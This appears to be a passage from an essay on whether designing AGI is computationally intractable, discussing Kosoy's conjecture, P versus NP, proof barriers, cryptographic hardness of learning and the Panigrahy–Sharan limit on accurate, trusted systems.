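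Now consider this question: is there a program of at most n bits that begins with the bits q and scores at least s on the test set? It is an NP question, because anyone who has the program can check its first bits and its score. If P = NP, some fast algorithm can answer it, and a designer can use the algorithm as follows:

1. Leave q empty and ask whether any program scores at least 0.5. If the answer is yes, try 0.75, and if it is no, try 0.25. After ten such questions, the designer knows the best possible test score to within 0.001. Set s to the highest score that got a yes.
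2. Ask whether a program that scores at least s can begin with 0. If so, write down 0. If not, write down 1.
3. Score what has been written so far as a complete program. If it reaches s, stop.
4. Otherwise, ask whether the next bit can be 0, write down the answer and go back to step 3.

Designing a million-bit program takes about a million questions. Since each answer takes polynomial time, so does the whole design. The finished program scores within about 0.02 of the best program of its length, allowing for errors in the test. The designer needs a larger test set for a smaller margin, but the set's size remains polynomial as long as the margin shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

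So if P = NP and scores are easy to estimate, the design problem is easy. An unconditional proof that the problem takes exponential time for a measure with easily estimated scores would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Kosoy's conjecture may be correct, but fully proving it for such a measure would require settling whether P = NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to establish the conjecture, because AGI design could still be easy.

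One could avoid this consequence by choosing a measure that takes more than polynomial time to estimate. An unconditional proof might then be possible, because theorists have proved that some problems take exponential time. But the difficulty might come from environments that demand calculations too large for any fast agent, human or artificial.

### Why known methods fall short

Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem runs programs without examining how they work, so it would remain valid if every computer had access to the same oracle. Complexity theorists say that such a proof relativises. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P = NP if every computer has one particular oracle, and P ≠ NP if every computer has a different one. A proof that relativises would give the same answer in both cases, so it can't settle whether P = NP. Hirahara's theorem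 about learning short programs shows that theorists can sometimes overcome this obstacle.

Another approach is to prove that some NP problem has no small circuits. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most proofs about circuits have the same pattern, which they called "natural". The proof identifies a property with three features:

- Most functions have it.
- A computer can quickly recognise it from a function's table of outputs.
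- No function with a small circuit has it.

A natural proof that P ≠ NP would include a fast test for a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack, so the test would distinguish those functions from random ones. But if cryptographers are right that strong pseudorandom generators exist, some functions with small circuits look random to every fast test. The proof could therefore be used to break codes that nearly everyone considers secure. The test would also solve a rough version of the minimum circuit size problem, so the difficulty of finding small circuits is an obstacle to proving that they don't exist.

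### What a conditional theorem could offer

A more realistic goal is to prove that AGI design is hard if some widely accepted assumption is true. For example, one might prove that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can reliably find a program that scores at human level in environments drawn from a stated distribution. Any fast method for designing AGI could then also be used to break codes. Such a proof would be strong evidence of intractability, since cryptographers have spent decades trying to break codes.

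There are already theorems of this kind about learning. Nanashima presents one in a talk on agnostic learning, in which the learner has to predict nearly as well as possible even if no rule fits the data perfectly. This is more like learning from human behaviour, which is never perfectly predictable. The theorem covers sources of data that a fast program picks at random. A single method can learn efficiently from such sources, on average, if and only if one-way functions don't exist. The number of examples needed is proportional to the size of the source's description and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

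Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) showed that average-case hardness of NP would not be enough by itself to prove intractability. In "Pessiland", a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, a single general method for continuing sequences would solve many learning tasks efficiently.

If one-way functions exist, these theorems imply only that some efficiently generated mixture of sources is hard to learn. To apply this to AGI, someone would also have to show that the tasks people perform are like that mixture. Nobody has done this, and a stronger cryptographic assumption wouldn't help to show it.

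### A limit on accurate and trusted systems

It is possible to prove some limits on AI without unproved assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
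- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a particular problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs halt on every input, and A itself always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that works roughly like this:

1. Take a program P as input, and run A to see whether it judges that P always halts.
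2. If A's answer is yes, run P with its own code as input, then output something different from the result.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when P is certain to finish. But if A answered yes about G, then G, given its own code as input, would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know". People who trust A can follow this reasoning and prove that G always halts.

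Another version concerns programs with a time limit of T steps. The system needs almost T steps to determine whether one particular program halts within the limit, while someone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't. If T is 10¹⁸, the system would need about 30 years at a billion steps a second. Panigrahy and Sharan also proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities, even if those can be off by up to 0.25.

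The theorem implies that developers can't build a flawless system that people justifiably trust and that matches people on every problem. This is a limit for anyone who wants an AI to certify software. Retraining A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because one can construct a new program that defeats the retrained system. But Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions might allow all three properties. An AGI can make mistakes and fail on some problems that people solve, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, nor does it address how hard an AGI is to find.

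If a person's reasoning follows a program, the same construction produces a question that she can't answer correctly but that colleagues who trust her can. By this definition, even an accurate and trusted human wouldn't be a human-level reasoner. Another AI that trusted A could also prove that G halts, so the limit applies to each system separately and doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### Refuting the conjecture with an algorithm

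The most direct refutation of Kosoy's conjecture would be a proof that an efficient design method works, for example that a polynomial-time algorithm always finds a program whose score is within a stated margin of the best for its length. This would refute the conjecture for that margin and that measure. A proof that P = NP would do the same wherever scores are easy to estimate. Neither proof would necessarily help anyone build an AGI, since a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.

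It would be more useful to prove that one efficient method can learn to act well in a realistic class of environments. Much of Kosoy's later work aims at something like this. She is looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior, a way of assigning initial probabilities to possible environments that meets these conditions:

- Simpler environments are more probable.
- The environments are rich enough to represent the real world.
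- For each environment, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in a feasible time.
- If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn which environment it is in without losing too much reward along the way.

Theorists already have efficient methods for environments with few states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Kosoy considers these methods inadequate because they don't allow for irreversible mistakes, usually include no preference for simplicity, and are too limited to describe the world. A world of 100 objects that can each be in ten states has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

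A learner therefore has to exploit the structure of its environment, such as parts that barely affect each other or processes that run at different speeds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a language for describing environments with these two kinds of structure. Finding the best policy for an environment described in this language takes time polynomial in the description's length. But the overview lists proofs about learning such environments as future work, so this isn't yet the refutation described above.

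### Has Kosoy changed her mind?

Kosoy doesn't appear to have retracted the 2015 conjecture, but some of her later views are hard to reconcile with it. In 2015 she thought the brain's heuristics were practically impossible to invent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, however, she writes that it "seems plausible" that deep learning algorithms already learn in the way a frugal universal prior requires. If so, developers have found an efficient general learning method without copying the brain, and theorists only have to explain why it works.

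She also suggests that evolution hints that intelligent agents have some guarantee of learning to do well in whatever environment they encounter. Natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape from lions, but their descendants can write code and design rockets. This kind of guarantee could exist even if evolution found the first suitable learner by luck, and it would give designers something definite to look for.

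Kosoy has also reconsidered one of her original arguments, the difficulty of time-limited Solomonoff induction. She now thinks the only obstacle may be hidden random information that is hard to guess, such as the seed of a pseudorandom generator. An efficient method might then predict well whenever it doesn't need to guess a long secret. She calls this a bold conjecture and hasn't proved it. If it is true, ordinary induction may be tractable even though the worst cases aren't.

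Kosoy does not necessarily expect AGI soon. In an undated comment, she wrote that "it's more likely than not that we actually have >15 years", apparently meaning before AI becomes an existential danger. A problem can take that long to solve without being intractable.

### Agreeing that an AGI exists

A system accepted as AGI would show that designing human-level AI is feasible with the knowledge and data its developers had. It wouldn't refute the claim that difficulty grows exponentially with program length, since human-level AGI might be an easy enough case, but it would remove the main practical reason to care about that claim.

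People may not agree on when someone has built an AGI. Guerzhoy concedes that some sceptics wouldn't accept a system even if experts couldn't tell its language from a person's. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone can formally prove that it is human-level, or even that such a system is possible. People would then have to test the system to settle disputes about whether to call it an AGI.

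Testing can establish a low failure rate but not perfection. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one task in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row on tasks drawn at random. If each task takes a person a month, producing human answers for comparison would take 250 years of work. Sceptics and developers would also have to agree beforehand on which tasks to draw from and how to grade them. Otherwise, judges could dismiss any success as narrow or excuse any failure as unimportant.

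The table below lists how different kinds of evidence would affect the claim that creating AGI is intractable.

| Evidence | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional proof that reaching a human-level score takes an infeasible number of steps | For | Decisive for the measure and the kind of designer it covers |
| Proof that any fast AGI designer could break secure codes | For | Strong if the environments are realistic |
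| NP-hardness in specially constructed environments | For | Weak, because designers may never face them |
| Proof that P ≠ NP | For | Very weak by itself, because AGI design could still be easy |
| Repeated failure to build an AGI | For | Weak, because there are many other possible explanations |
| Hardness proof that applies equally to a task machines have learned | Neither | None |
| Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem | Neither | None, because it concerns what a finished system can do |
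| Proof that P = NP | Against | Decisive against exponential growth if scores are easy to estimate, but weak in practice if the algorithm is slow |
| Efficient learning method with a guarantee for realistic environments | Against | Strong |
| AI systems that gain new abilities but fall short of AGI | Against | Strong for those abilities, weaker for the ones still missing |
| An AGI that sceptics accept | Against | Decisive about feasibility at human level, but not about how difficulty grows |
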